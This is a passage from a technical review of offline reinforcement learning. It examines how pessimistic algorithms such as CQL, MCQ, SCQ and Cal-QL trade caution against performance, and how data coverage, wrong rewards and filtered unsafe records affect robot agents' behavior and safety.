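Results on D4RL's walking robots are less direct evidence because these tests do not deliberately place the robot in an unfamiliar state. PessORL had a higher average score than CQL on 15 of 16 datasets, though many of the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. The exception was expert data for HalfCheetah, where PessORL scored 71, compared with 80 for CQL and 94 for cloning. Li and colleagues attribute the weak results on expert data to values that were too low.

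PessORL also gives limited help with recovery. Its backups use only recorded transitions and its actor trains only on recorded states, so neither network learns from attempts to leave the alcove. A low value for the alcove may discourage the robot from entering, but it does not identify the way out. Finding the way out depends on how the networks generalize from nearby states. The maze results suggest that they can generalize well enough in a simple space, but Li and colleagues concede that even the detection of unfamiliar states may be imprecise in high-dimensional spaces.

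### How good and how broad the data are

Another approach is to vary the data and see which algorithms cope. Schweighofer and colleagues (2021), in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built 150 datasets from six small environments and trained nine algorithms on each, five times over, for a total of 6,750 policies. The behavior policies ranged from random to expert, with mixtures in between. Two numbers described each dataset:

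- **Trajectory quality** is the average return, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best policy found by ordinary training scores 1. If those two policies earn 20 and 120, a dataset that averages 70 has a quality of 0.5.
- **State-action coverage** is the number of different state-action pairs, relative to the number in a same-sized dataset recorded during ordinary training. A dataset with 30,000 different pairs has a coverage of 0.5 if the reference has 60,000.

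Cloning worked well only when quality was high. Deep Q-networks (DQN), which apply Q-learning with no safeguard against unsupported actions, needed high coverage. BCQ, CQL and critic-regularized regression (a third constrained method) worked well with high quality, high coverage or moderate amounts of both. Pessimism therefore makes more kinds of data usable, though the data must still be good or broad. Its advantage over DQN was greatest when the data were good but narrow.

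*The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) supports this result. When the researchers made sure the data had broad coverage, DQN improved substantially, but CQL gained little because it could already learn from good trajectories.

Whether coverage or quality matters more also depends on the task. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024), which studies games with very large numbers of players, found that performance followed coverage closely. Quality was a weaker predictor except at the extremes of expert and fully random data. *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) likewise found that coverage mattered more than quality in job scheduling, but it attributes this to two features of scheduling that many tasks lack: the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly, and every trajectory has the same length.

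Coverage is also a crude measure. Schweighofer and colleagues' count includes pairs that no good policy would use, unlike the coverage ratio in the theory. Counting pairs made sense in their six main environments, which were all deterministic and had a limited set of actions, but for a robot with continuous movements, almost every recorded pair is unique.

*Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* points out that it is extremely hard to estimate even roughly how much of the state space the data cover. The difficulty grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the limits of the state space may be unknown. One simple indicator is the volume of the box bounded by the lowest and highest recorded values of each variable. But if the delivery robot always drove along the walls of a hall, this indicator would count the middle of the floor as covered,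 although the robot never went there.

### When ordinary algorithms are enough

The early experiments with random data suggested that broad data make pessimism less necessary. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, tested this with a procedure called ExORL:

1. An exploring agent collects data without seeing the task's reward. Depending on the method, it acts at random, seeks out states whose outcomes it predicts badly, tries to cover as many states as possible, or learns a range of different skills.
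2. The researchers calculate the task's reward for every recorded transition.
3. An offline algorithm learns from the result.

The comparison included cloning, three pessimistic methods and plain TD3, which is TD3+BC without the cloning term. On exploratory data from simulated robots, plain TD3 usually did best. TD3+BC did best when the data came from an agent trained on one task and the test used that same task. The cloning term therefore helped with narrow data but hurt performance with broad data. Yarats and colleagues suggest that TD3+BC struggles with mixed data because it stays close to many different behaviors, most of which do not help with the new task.

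Exploratory data were also more useful for new tasks. On a simulated two-legged walker, TD3's average score over four tasks was 106 per cent higher with exploratory data than with data from an agent that had learned only to stand. Part of this difference arises because TD3 performs poorly on narrow data.

TD3 often needed only a modest amount of exploratory data to do well. With the dataset fixed at a million transitions, it did almost as well on new tasks with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. On the original task, a fairly small share of exploratory data let TD3 match the score of TD3+BC trained on purely task-specific data.

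Broad data do not help if they cover the wrong states. In a reaching task with a robot arm, random movement produced better data than all eight more sophisticated exploration methods, because those methods took the arm outside its workspace. On a running task, the learned policies fell well short of the best possible policy, probably because the exploration methods rarely reached high-reward states. Park and colleagues advise practitioners to prioritize coverage over quality when collecting data, particularly around states that the best policy would visit.

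All of this exploration took place in simulators, where a fall does no harm. When trials are dangerous, engineers often can't broaden the data in this way. Broad data can also make an agent more sensitive to wrong rewards.

### New environments

*The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) tested offline methods in environments that differed from those in the data. It used Procgen, a set of two-dimensional video games, and WebShop, a simulated shopping website. Agents learned from a limited number of game levels or written shopping instructions and were then tested on new ones. The offline methods did worse there than agents that had learned by trying actions themselves.

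Pessimistic methods had no advantage over cloning either. An earlier version of the work, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reports that cloning typically did better than both offline reinforcement learning and sequence modeling, which treats a trajectory like text to be continued. Offline methods were also well behind on the levels they had trained on, so new environments do not account for the whole gap.

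In a new level, nearly every state is unfamiliar, so the agent's behavior depends mainly on how its networks generalize the values or actions they learned to those states.

### The shape of pessimism

Pessimism changes the learned values, so it also changes what the networks generalize to new environments. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the pattern of the pessimism matters more for generalization than the amount, whereas a common view is that more pessimism makes generalization worse.

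An example is the rotational reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. The shoulder sits somewhere on a circle, and the hand has to reach the center. The agent trains with the shoulder in four positions, 90 degrees apart, and is tested with it at other angles. Rotating the whole arm changes nothing important, so the correct value of each action stays the same.

Weltevrede and colleagues measure the amount of pessimism by the largest difference between a true value and its pessimistic counterpart. To separate the effect of pessimism from the algorithm that produces it, they choose the pessimistic values themselves and train a network to reproduce them. Their main theorem makes these assumptions:

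- The states that the best policy visits in the training and test environments are all rotations of the same basic set, or are related by some similar symmetry.
- The true values do not change under this symmetry.
- The pessimistic values match across the training environments.
- In every training state, the best action keeps a large enough lead over every wrong action.
- The network is infinitely wide and fits the training values exactly.

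According to the theorem, the policy will very probably be optimal in the test environments under these conditions, however large the pessimism. The proof that the required lead doesn't depend on the amount of pessimism relies on the doubtful assumption that a pessimistic value is never larger in absolute size than the true one. If the true value is 1 and the pessimism is 10, the pessimistic value is −9, which is larger in absolute size. As written, the proof therefore does not establish the result for unlimited pessimism.

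A second theorem states that mild pessimism with the wrong pattern can generalize worse than extreme pessimism with the right pattern. In its counterexample, the correct action earns a reward of 1 and ends the task, while the other two actions do nothing. At γ = 0.95, each useless action has a value of 0.95 because it delays the reward by one step. Pessimism could lower the values of the useless actions by 1 at some training angles but not at others.

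| Angle | Correct action | Useless action A | Useless action B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (training) | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90° (training) | 1 | −0.05 | 0.95 |
| 180° (training) | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 270° (training) | 1 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 45° (test) | 1 | 0.45 | 1.16 |

The correct action has the highest value at every training angle. But if we plot the values of A and B as a point, the four training points lie on a circle, a quarter turn apart. A network that continues this pattern gives B a value of about 1.16 at 45 degrees. The agent then keeps taking B, which leaves it where it is, and never gets any reward. Uneven pessimism has produced an overestimate between the training angles, even though none of the training values was too high.

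Weltevrede and colleagues tested the idea on the reacher with networks of ordinary size. In the symmetric version, they subtracted the same amount from the value of every action except the best one. In the asymmetric version, they varied the values of two wrong actions with the angle, much as in the table above. Scores are average returns over 50 runs, and a perfect score is about 1.

| Amount of pessimism | Symmetric, training | Symmetric, test | Asymmetric, training | Asymmetric, test |
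|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.23 |

At a pessimism of 1, both versions were perfect in training, but they scored 0.99 and 0.68 in the test. A developer who checked only the four training positions would have seen no difference between them.

The researchers penalized only the wrong actions, so a larger penalty gave the best action a larger lead and raised the symmetric scores from 0.76 to 0.99. An offline algorithm doesn't know which actions are wrong, and it may penalize the best one because it is rare. The improvement is therefore not evidence that real algorithms should be more pessimistic.

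### Correcting the shape

In real offline learning, the data determine the pattern of pessimism, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained IQL and CQL on ten trajectories with the shoulder in a single position. The trajectories came from an expert, from a version of the expert that acted at random 60 per cent of the time, or half from each. They compared two ways of using the known symmetry. Data augmentation adds rotated copies of the observations to the training data. A consistency loss penalizes the network when its outputs differ between an observation and a rotated copy. Both methods used only 90-degree rotations, and the test again covered other angles.

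| Algorithm and data | Neither | Data augmentation | Consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| IQL, mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| IQL, mostly random | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| CQL, expert | 0.54 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| CQL, mixed | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| CQL, mostly random | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both techniques helped a lot. The consistency loss was clearly better than the other technique for IQL on the mixed and mostly random data, but it had little or no advantage for CQL on those datasets. The IQL figures come from applying the techniques to the policy. Applying them only to the value estimates left IQL's test score on expert data at about 0.5, because IQL still extracted its policy from the original observations alone and so never trained it on the states where symmetric values would matter.

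These results come from two algorithms tested on one small simulated arm with nine possible actions. The remedy also requires the designer to know the symmetry in advance, and few buildings or groups of patients are exact copies of one another. The experiments show that uneven pessimism can cause failures in new environments, but not how often it does so in larger tasks.

### Accidental gaps

Routine patterns in the data can make pessimism uneven. Suppose the delivery robot's building has two identical junctions, and turning right is worth 0.3 more than turning left at both. At the first, 90 per cent of the recorded trips turned left, only because most parcels that month were for offices on that side. At the second, half the trips went each way. With the settings from the earlier CQL example, the penalty at the first junction lowers the estimated value of turning right by 0.4 and raises that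 of turning left by 0.044. At the second junction it changes neither. The robot therefore turns left at the first junction and right at the second, even though right is better at both.

The parcel schedule determines which actions the robot is cautious about, and collecting more logs under the same schedule would not change them. CQL would apply the same penalty if the drivers had avoided the right turn because the floor there was weak.

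## Can pessimism be made milder without losing its protection?

Blanket caution can keep the delivery robot from making a useful right turn, but dropping it would bring back the overestimates that made the early algorithms fail. Researchers have designed milder rules that relax the penalty where they expect value estimates to be reliable. Each rule relies on an assumption, such as that similar actions have similar values, and protects the agent only as far as that assumption holds.

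### A value just below the best recorded action

To keep an agent away from an unsupported action, an algorithm doesn't have to make the action look terrible. Some supported action only has to look better. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Mildly Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a method on this observation. Mildly conservative Q-learning (MCQ) updates supported actions with the ordinary backup and gives every unsupported action the value

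max over supported a′ of Q(s, a′) − δ

where δ is a small positive number. Suppose the supported actions in some state have values of 2, 3 and 5, and δ is 0.01. Every unsupported action then gets 4.99, whether the network had put it at 9 or at −9. The agent takes the action worth 5, and the backup also uses 5, so no error spreads.

If the support is known exactly, the resulting policy does at least as well as the behavior policy. For methods that keep the policy close to the data, Lyu and colleagues prove only that any loss relative to the behavior policy is bounded by a term proportional to 1/(1 − γ)², a factor of 10,000 at γ = 0.99. They take this as evidence that MCQ is better, but a loose bound doesn't show that a method performs badly.

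The 4.99 is a placeholder, and the action's true value could be −100. The agent avoids the action only because 4.99 is less than 5, so a network that misjudges either number by slightly more than 0.01 can reverse the order.

The full algorithm has to estimate the support, and it doesn't subtract δ. It trains a generative network to imitate the behavior policy, as BCQ does, and samples N actions from it (ten by default). The highest value among the samples becomes the target for actions that the learned policy proposes. The margin now comes from the chance that all ten samples miss the best action. Suppose the best action is worth 10, every other recorded action is worth 0, and the generative network is perfect:

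- If the best action makes up 1 per cent of the data, the target for an unsupported action averages about 1.
- At 10 per cent, the target averages about 6.5.
- At 90 per cent, it falls short of 10 by about a billionth.

The margin is therefore wide when good actions are rare and practically disappears when the data come from a consistent expert.

Lyu and colleagues also prove a limit on the harm from an imperfect generative network. If the network puts at most a share ε of its probability in the wrong place, the target exceeds the best supported value by no more than

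(1 − (1 − 2ε)ᴺ) · r_max / (1 − γ)

With rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.99 and N = 10, this limit is 2 at ε = 0.001, 18 at ε = 0.01 and 89 at ε = 0.1. No return can exceed 100, so the limit guarantees almost nothing when the network misplaces a tenth of its probability. Lyu and colleagues did not test MCQ with a deliberately bad generative network. They tracked average Q-values on one dataset and saw no overestimation, but they averaged over recorded actions, and errors at unsupported actions would affect that average only after spreading to the recorded ones.

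MCQ's reported gains were largest on poor data. On twelve D4RL walking datasets, which exclude the three with only expert data, it averaged 72.8, compared with 59.9 for IQL and 59.1 for CQL. On random data for Hopper, it scored 31.8 to CQL's 7.9. These results required tuning the weight on the ordinary loss for each task. Weights between 0.7 and 1 generally worked, while much lower ones made the Q-values collapse.

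### Trusting estimates near the data

MCQ treats all unsupported actions alike, however close they are to recorded ones. In *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (SCQ), Shimizu, Hong and colleagues (2024) instead penalize an action only if it is at least a certain distance from the nearest recorded action in the same state. They reason that neural networks interpolate well between examples but extrapolate badly beyond them. If the data contain forces of 0.4 and 0.6 on a joint, SCQ keeps the network's estimate for 0.5 but lowers its estimate for 2.0.

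Shimizu and colleagues assume that the estimate for any action near the data is wrong by at most ε. They then prove that, with a suitable penalty, no estimate exceeds the true value by more than ε. The penalty limits overestimates for distant actions, but the accuracy of estimates for nearby actions is only assumed, and that assumption can fail where consequences change abruptly. Suppose the delivery robot drives along a loading dock, and its logs contain steering angles from 0 to 5 degrees, all harmless. At 6 degrees, a wheel goes over the edge. A smooth network will give 6 degrees nearly the same value as 5, and SCQ will not correct it if the threshold is 2 degrees.

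*Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also trusts estimates near the data, but it accepts that some of them will be wrong and limits how far the errors spread. Its backup target mixes two maxima:

r + γ · [ λ · (max over actions near the data) + (1 − λ) · (max over recorded actions) ]

Suppose the maximum over nearby actions adds an error of 0.1 at every backup. At γ = 0.99, the accumulated error settles near 9.9 if λ is 1 and near 2.5 if λ is 0.25. Mixing the maxima therefore protects the estimates for earlier states, but the robot on the dock is still at risk because its policy can pick an overrated action near the data.

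SCQ's practical version measures distance with a generative network that reconstructs each action. An action counts as unfamiliar if its reconstruction error is at least the average error over the dataset. Unless all the errors are equal, some recorded actions exceed that average, so SCQ can penalize them too. Shimizu and colleagues acknowledge that the network may mistake familiar actions for unfamiliar ones. For safety, the opposite mistake is worse, because a dangerous action that the network reconstructs well gets no penalty.

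Over 15 walking datasets, SCQ averaged 80.3 and CQL 70.4. On six D4RL mazes, the averages were 79.2 and 50.6. When Shimizu and colleagues removed the penalty from SCQ, its score on one HalfCheetah dataset fell from 98.8 to 13.4. Removing it made little difference in the two largest mazes, where one score fell from 67.2 to 61.6 and the other rose from 60.0 to 62.6. The maze version of SCQ also includes a cloning term, which probably provided much of the protection there.

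They also trained SCQ on random samples of 50, 30 and 10 per cent of the data. It usually did better than a version that replaced the penalty with layer normalization, a standard way of stabilizing a network. But a random sample covers roughly the same range of behavior as the full dataset, so these results don't show what happens when values change abruptly just outside that range.

### Adjusting the constraint during training

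Automatic constraint policy optimization (ACPO), from Han and colleagues, makes no fixed choice between matching the support, matching the density and cloning. Its setting λ moves the policy along that scale during training. The engineer sets a minimum, ε, for how probable the learned policy's actions must be under the behavior policy:

average over states and actions of log π_β(a|s) ≥ ε

λ rises when the average falls below the minimum, which moves the policy towards cloning, and falls when the average is above it. In the experiments, λ often rose early in training and then declined. Han and colleagues attribute this to value estimates being unreliable early on and more reliable later. On six datasets, ACPO did better than versions with λ fixed at values that gave a support constraint, a density constraint or near-cloning.

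Like BEAR's limit, this one applies to an average, so a policy can satisfy it despite large departures in particular states. If the minimum is log 0.05, or about −3.00, a policy could take an action with a probability of 0.9 in half the states and one with a probability of 0.003 in the other half. Its average log probability would be about −2.96, which satisfies the constraint. ACPO also uses the same λ in every state, so it doesn't resolve the conflict between hallways and rooms in the earlier maze.

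Han and colleagues measured how a poor model of the behavior policy affects performance. They ran ACPO on nine walking datasets with two models of that policy, a simple bell curve and a generative network like the one in BCQ. The results were similar on most datasets, but the generative network led to clearly lower scores on two. To find out why, they added random noise to recorded actions and checked how much probability each model assigned to the altered actions. The generative network did not consistently assign them a low enough probability, which weakened the constraint. MCQ and SCQ depend on the same type of network to identify familiar actions.

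### Extending the support

Chen and colleagues go further and let the agent learn from its own untested proposals. Their method, ISEP, trains the state value V(s) on a mixture:

(1 − p) · (IQL's lopsided error on recorded actions) + p · (squared error on the policy's own actions)

At p = 0, the value estimate depends only on recorded actions. A larger p gives more weight to actions the policy proposes, which may be unsupported by the data and overrated.

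Chen and colleagues prove that V(s) will not exceed the best possible value V*, with a probability that depends on the quality of the data, if

p ≤ g / (V_max − V* + g)

Here g is how far an estimate based on recorded actions falls short of V*, and V_max, the limit on the estimates, is twice the largest possible return. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, so V_max is 200. If V* is 80 and g is 10, then p can be at most 0.077. A p of 0.3 would require a g of about 51, so the estimate would be only about 29 when 80 is possible. Under the theorem, p can never exceed 0.5 with rewards in this range.

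Values of p from 0.3 to 0.5 gave the best scores in the experiments, but they usually lie outside the guarantee. An engineer can't check offline whether a setting is covered, because g depends on the unknown V*. The guarantee also covers only the estimated value of a state, so an agent whose estimate is below V* can still choose a harmful action.

In one of their tests, the hazard lies outside the data. The agent makes a single decision, picking a point on a plane, and the dataset covers a square from −2 to 2 in each direction. The best point is the corner (2, 2), with a reward of 100, and the reward falls smoothly with distance from it. The same formula would predict a reward of 20 at (4, 4), but a danger zone there gives −1,000. With p at 0.3 or 0.5, the policy found the region around the best point and mostly avoided the danger zone, but with p at 1 it went into the zone.

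This directly tests what happens when the smoothness assumption fails, but on a toy problem where the danger zone is well away from the data. If it were at (2.5, 2.5), the dataset would look the same, and a p of 0.3 might be too high.

On D4RL, results also worsened when p was too large. At 0.9 and above, training diverged on every task tested and scores were negative. With moderate settings, ISEP averaged 84.0 on nine walking datasets, compared with 77.0 for IQL. A version with a more flexible policy averaged 91.5, so about half of the total gain over IQL came from that change.

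### New information from a simulator

None of these methods can show what an unsupported action would do, because the dataset doesn't contain that information. In the June 2026 robot study, Yu and colleagues got new information from simulators built from scans of the robot's workspace. "Without real-world experience" in their title means that the improvement required no further trials on the real robot.

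They first trained generative policies on 890 human demonstrations of eight tasks, such as pouring a ball from a cup and picking up a credit card. They then froze each policy and trained a second network to steer it by choosing the random input from which it generates an action, much as in LASER. The simulator shows which of the available actions lead to success.

The table gives average success rates in per cent.

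| Training method | In simulation | On the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 1.8 | 37.8 |
| No constraint | 61.8 | 17.8 |
| Cloning penalty | 62.4 | 26.9 |
| Small corrections to the original policy's actions | 68.3 | 59.5 |
| Steering within the support | 76.1 | 79.2 |
| Steering plus small corrections | 76.2 | 89.9 |

Training without a constraint raised the success rate in simulation but lowered it on the real robot. On a lightbulb-screwing task, the unconstrained policy succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time in simulation but 37.5 per cent in reality, where it used too much force and pulled the lamp's stand off the table. The real success rates come from only 8 to 24 trials per task, but the differences between the averages are large.

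The results are also evidence for relaxing the constraint slightly. Small corrections, which can take the robot just outside the support, raised the success rate from 79.2 to 89.9 per cent. The steered robot finished its tasks in 36.8 per cent fewer steps than with the original policy.

The method depends on the original policy's actions working in reality much as they do in simulation, and on that policy already containing the right behavior. Yu and colleagues tested this by changing the task. A policy trained to grasp bottles learned to pick up a carrot 67 per cent of the time, because it had sometimes pinched bottles by the neck. A policy trained on cups had no pinching motion to build on and failed. When the researchers placed unfamiliar cubes around the bottle, further training in simulation brought the success rate to 56 per cent, but only on one side of the workspace. They did not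 measure how often failures in these tests were dangerous.

### Learning after deployment

An agent can also get new information from the results of its actions. In *Offline RL Policies Should Be Trained to Be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) argue that a dataset often fits several possible environments, so the best policy should depend on everything the agent has seen since deployment, not just on its current state.

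Suppose the delivery robot faces two doors, and its logs don't show which one is locked. A fixed policy that prefers the left door will keep trying it even if it never opens. An adaptive policy will go to the right door once it learns that the left one is locked. Ghosh and colleagues propose an algorithm that trains several value functions on the same data. During deployment, it gives more weight to the value functions that best fit the observed results, and the policy acts on the current weights.

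This method replaces blanket caution with two assumptions: at least one of the value functions is roughly right, and the agent can recover from the mistakes it makes while finding out which one. Trying a locked door delays the robot by a few seconds, but putting a wheel over the edge of the dock ends the trial. The method aims to maximize expected return across the possible environments, so it will accept a small chance of disaster unless the reward function penalizes disaster heavily enough.

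Other agents continue training after deployment, and value estimates that are too low can make them temporarily worse. Suppose offline training produces a policy with a true value of 50, but CQL estimates it at −10. While exploring, the agent tries a worse action and earns 20. Since 20 is more than −10, the agent switches to the worse action and loses some of its skill. It recovers only after further experience corrects the estimate for the original policy.

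Cal-QL, which Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues introduced in 2023, addresses this by calibration. It stops CQL from pushing values below those of a reference policy, usually the behavior policy. In CQL's loss, the term that lowers the values of the learned policy's actions becomes

E over a from π of [ max( Q(s, a), V_ref(s) ) ]

where V_ref(s) is the reference policy's value, estimated from recorded returns. Once an action's value falls below V_ref(s), this term no longer lowers it. If the behavior policy is worth 40 in the example, the offline policy's estimate stays near 40 or above, and an action that earns 20 no longer looks better. An action worth 45 still might, so calibration limits the loss of skill but doesn't rule it out. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL did better than earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks with further online training.

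Cal-QL relies on an accurate reference value. If a few lucky runs make V_ref(s) too high, the algorithm stops correcting overrated actions too early.

MCQ's higher values for unsupported actions may also help once exploration begins. Lyu and colleagues trained several methods offline on six walking tasks with random or mixed data, then gave each method 100,000 steps of online practice. MCQ outperformed CQL, IQL and TD3+BC on all six tasks.

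### Is the mildest sufficient pessimism best?

Lyu and colleagues argue that conservatism should be "as mild as possible", and their D4RL results seem to support this. Later comparisons that include their method, MCQ, are much less favorable. The table gives average scores.

| Comparison | MCQ | CQL | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, 15 walking datasets | 79.2 | 67.3 | 67.6 |
| Shimizu and colleagues, the same tasks | 70.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |
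| Han and colleagues, seven NeoRL-2 datasets | 52.8 | 56.7 | 64.1 |

Shimizu and colleagues could not reproduce the original MCQ scores. When they reran the official code with ten random seeds, MCQ's lead over CQL disappeared. They also tuned MCQ for the mazes, where it scored zero on most tasks. They were promoting a rival method and may have tuned MCQ less thoroughly than its inventors, but an engineer who adopts the method would face the same difficulty.

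NeoRL-2 is a harder test because its datasets are limited in size and coverage. MCQ's average score was lower than plain cloning's 62.1. On three of the seven tasks, it scored between 19 and 44 points below the policy that collected the data. In theory, MCQ should always do at least as well as that policy, but the proof assumes that the algorithm knows the support exactly.

The claim is also hard to apply because an engineer has to know how large a penalty is "sufficient." ISEP's best setting was an intermediate level of caution, which Chen and colleagues found by running the trained policies. An engineer who can't run trials won't learn that a penalty was too mild until after deployment. The smallest penalty also isn't necessarily the least harmful, since Weltevrede and colleagues' counterexample shows that a small, uneven penalty can lead to worse generalization than a large, even one.

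Most of this evidence comes from simulated robots that lose only reward when they fall. A method can earn a high average score in these simulations even if it occasionally takes a disastrous action. The loading-dock robot would need a penalty large enough to prevent even one such action, and the D4RL and NeoRL-2 averages don't show how large that is.

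## Is an agent safe if it stays within its data?

If the delivery robot's logs contain no trip over the edge of the loading dock, a robot that never leaves the logged states and actions won't go over it either. This suggests that we could make an agent safe by keeping only the safe records and relying on pessimism to hold the agent to them. This works only if the data really are safe and the agent can do its task without leaving them. Much of the evidence for this approach comes from an experiment in which researchers trained agents on the wrong rewards.

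### Good behavior from wrong rewards

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each reward in well-known datasets with zero, a random number between 0 and 1, or its own negative. In the Hopper task, the true reward is mainly for staying upright and moving forward, so the negated reward favors falling over at once.

The table gives scores on D4RL's scale for adversarially trained actor-critic (ATAC), an offline method with a provable form of pessimism. "Medium" data come from a partly trained policy, "varied" data from many policies, and "mixed" data from a partly trained policy and an expert.

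| Dataset | Data average | Cloning | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, random | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, varied | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| HalfCheetah, medium | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, mixed | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium Hopper data, all three wrong rewards led to higher scores than the true one. Agents trained on the negated reward stayed upright for an average of 998 steps out of a possible 1,000, compared with 457 in the data.

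A Hopper recording stops when the robot falls, and Li and colleagues also removed the falls from the corrupted datasets. The remaining data showed only upright robots, so an agent that gives a low value to anything unrecorded will avoid falling whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this a "survival instinct", but the agent is only staying within the data, which in this task happens to require staying upright. Removing the falls does not by itself explain the high scores, since ATAC scored only 88 when trained with the true reward on data without the falls.

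### Leaving the data as a cost

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained Markov decision process that nobody wrote down:

maximize E[ Σ γᵗ r̃(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the data, whether or not it is correct. The cost c is 1 for a state-action pair outside the support and 0 for a pair inside it.

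The proof uses the fact that a pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the data, including one that gives −R for each step outside the support. A simplified version shows why this keeps the agent inside. Suppose the recorded rewards lie between 0 and 1, some policy never leaves the data, and there is no sampling error. That policy averages at least 0 per step. A learned policy that spends a share p of its time outside the data averages at most (1 − p) − pR. If it must do at least as well as the first policy, then

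p ≤ 1/(1 + R)

At R = 99, the agent can spend at most 1 per cent of its time outside the data. The argument doesn't use the true reward, so this bound also holds when the agent is trained on a wrong one.

The limit applies to discounted time, which weakens the result for long tasks. At γ = 0.99, everything after about step 460 makes up only 1 per cent of discounted time, so an agent could leave the data at that point in every run, never return, and still satisfy the limit. Even at R = 9,999, it could leave permanently at about step 920.

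The constraint applies to whole sequences of actions, not just to each action separately. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where the agent must reach a key and avoid lava. A recording ends as soon as the agent touches the lava, but can continue indefinitely once the agent reaches the key. Pessimistic value iteration found the key with all three wrong rewards, because it counts a short recording as having the worst possible return. Cloning failed because a clone can take a recorded step that leads to a place where the recordings end. A pessimistic agent looks further ahead and avoids that step.

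If the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the agent will, with high probability, visit only safe states. The people or programs that produced the data need not have acted safely, since an engineer can delete the unsafe records afterwards. Li and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning is "intrinsically safe" on such data, without a separate model of the safety constraint.

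### When the reward still matters

Staying within the data determines the agent's behavior only if the data allow few ways to do so. The varied Hopper data allow many, and wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score from 102 to between 48 and 77. In HalfCheetah, every recording lasts 1,000 steps, so good runs are no longer than bad ones. Scores with wrong rewards were close to those of behavior cloning on the medium data and well below them on the mixed data.

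Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms. They found the effect in many of the datasets, including several robot-arm tasks in which a recording ends early only if the arm succeeds. On one of these tasks, inserting a peg, ATAC succeeded 82 per cent of the time with the true reward and between 83 and 92 per cent with the wrong ones, compared with 58 per cent for cloning. But the effect depends on the algorithm as well as the data. On medium data for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, CQL scored 81 with the true reward and 2, 1 and 15 with the wrong ones.

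The researchers also chose each algorithm's level of pessimism by testing up to four settings and keeping the one with the best true score, which requires knowing the true reward.

These findings complicate the advice to collect broad data. Broad coverage raises the best score an agent can reach with a correct reward, but it also gives an agent trained on a wrong reward more behavior to choose from. A narrow dataset of good behavior protects against mistakes in the reward. The same protection is a drawback if the data are bad. Li and colleagues warn that an agent may reproduce social biases in its data, and that relabeling the data with a different reward can't easily correct those biases.

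### Removing the unsafe records

Li and colleagues tested the safety result on 16 datasets from Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot incurs a cost when it breaks a safety rule. A simple "point" robot or a car has to reach goals, press buttons, push objects or drive in circles. The researchers deleted every transition with a cost and trained ATAC and a second pessimistic algorithm, PSPI, on the rest, without giving either algorithm any information about costs.

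The limit on total cost was 34.29 per run. Li and colleagues report that the agents generally had low costs except on the circle tasks, but their own numbers are less favorable:

- ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 of the 16 tasks, and PSPI on 6.
- On the four circle tasks, costs were between 2.4 and 6 times the limit.
- Both algorithms also exceeded the limit on the harder goal task for the point robot, by a factor of more than two, and on the two button tasks for the car, by up to 25 per cent.

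Specialized methods, which learned from the full data and knew the limit, did no better by this measure. The best one for each task, by the benchmark's criterion, stayed within the limit on 7 tasks. So deleting unsafe records and relying on pessimism seems to have been competitive with specialized methods. Li and colleagues suggest that the circle data may be hard to learn from safely, although one specialized method met the limit on the easier circle task for the point robot.

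The results are much weaker as a test of the theorem. An agent that visits only safe states should have a cost of zero, but no agent came close. ATAC's lowest cost was 0.51 times the limit, or about 17 per run, even though it had learned from data with no costs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their theory ignores the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the data. Staying within a safe dataset may be enough to make an agent safe, but current algorithms don't reliably do it.

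Filtering also requires knowing which transitions were harmful. In these experiments, the simulator supplied that information. An engineer with real logs would have to get it from another source, and any harm nobody noticed would remain in the data.

### Four cases

The rule "stay within the data" uses familiarity as a test for harm. An action can be familiar or unfamiliar, and harmless or harmful, so there are four possible cases.

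| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | Allowed, correctly. The robot takes its usual corridor. | Allowed, wrongly. The robot repeats a recorded shortcut that damages a door. |
| **Unfamiliar** | Avoided, wrongly. The robot never uses a new ramp that is perfectly safe. | Avoided, correctly. The robot stays away from the edge of the dock. |

The Hopper experiments show that harmful behavior can easily become familiar. Li and colleagues had to delete the recorded falls because the algorithm can learn from them that the fallen state is part of the data. The agent could then stay within its data by lying on the ground.

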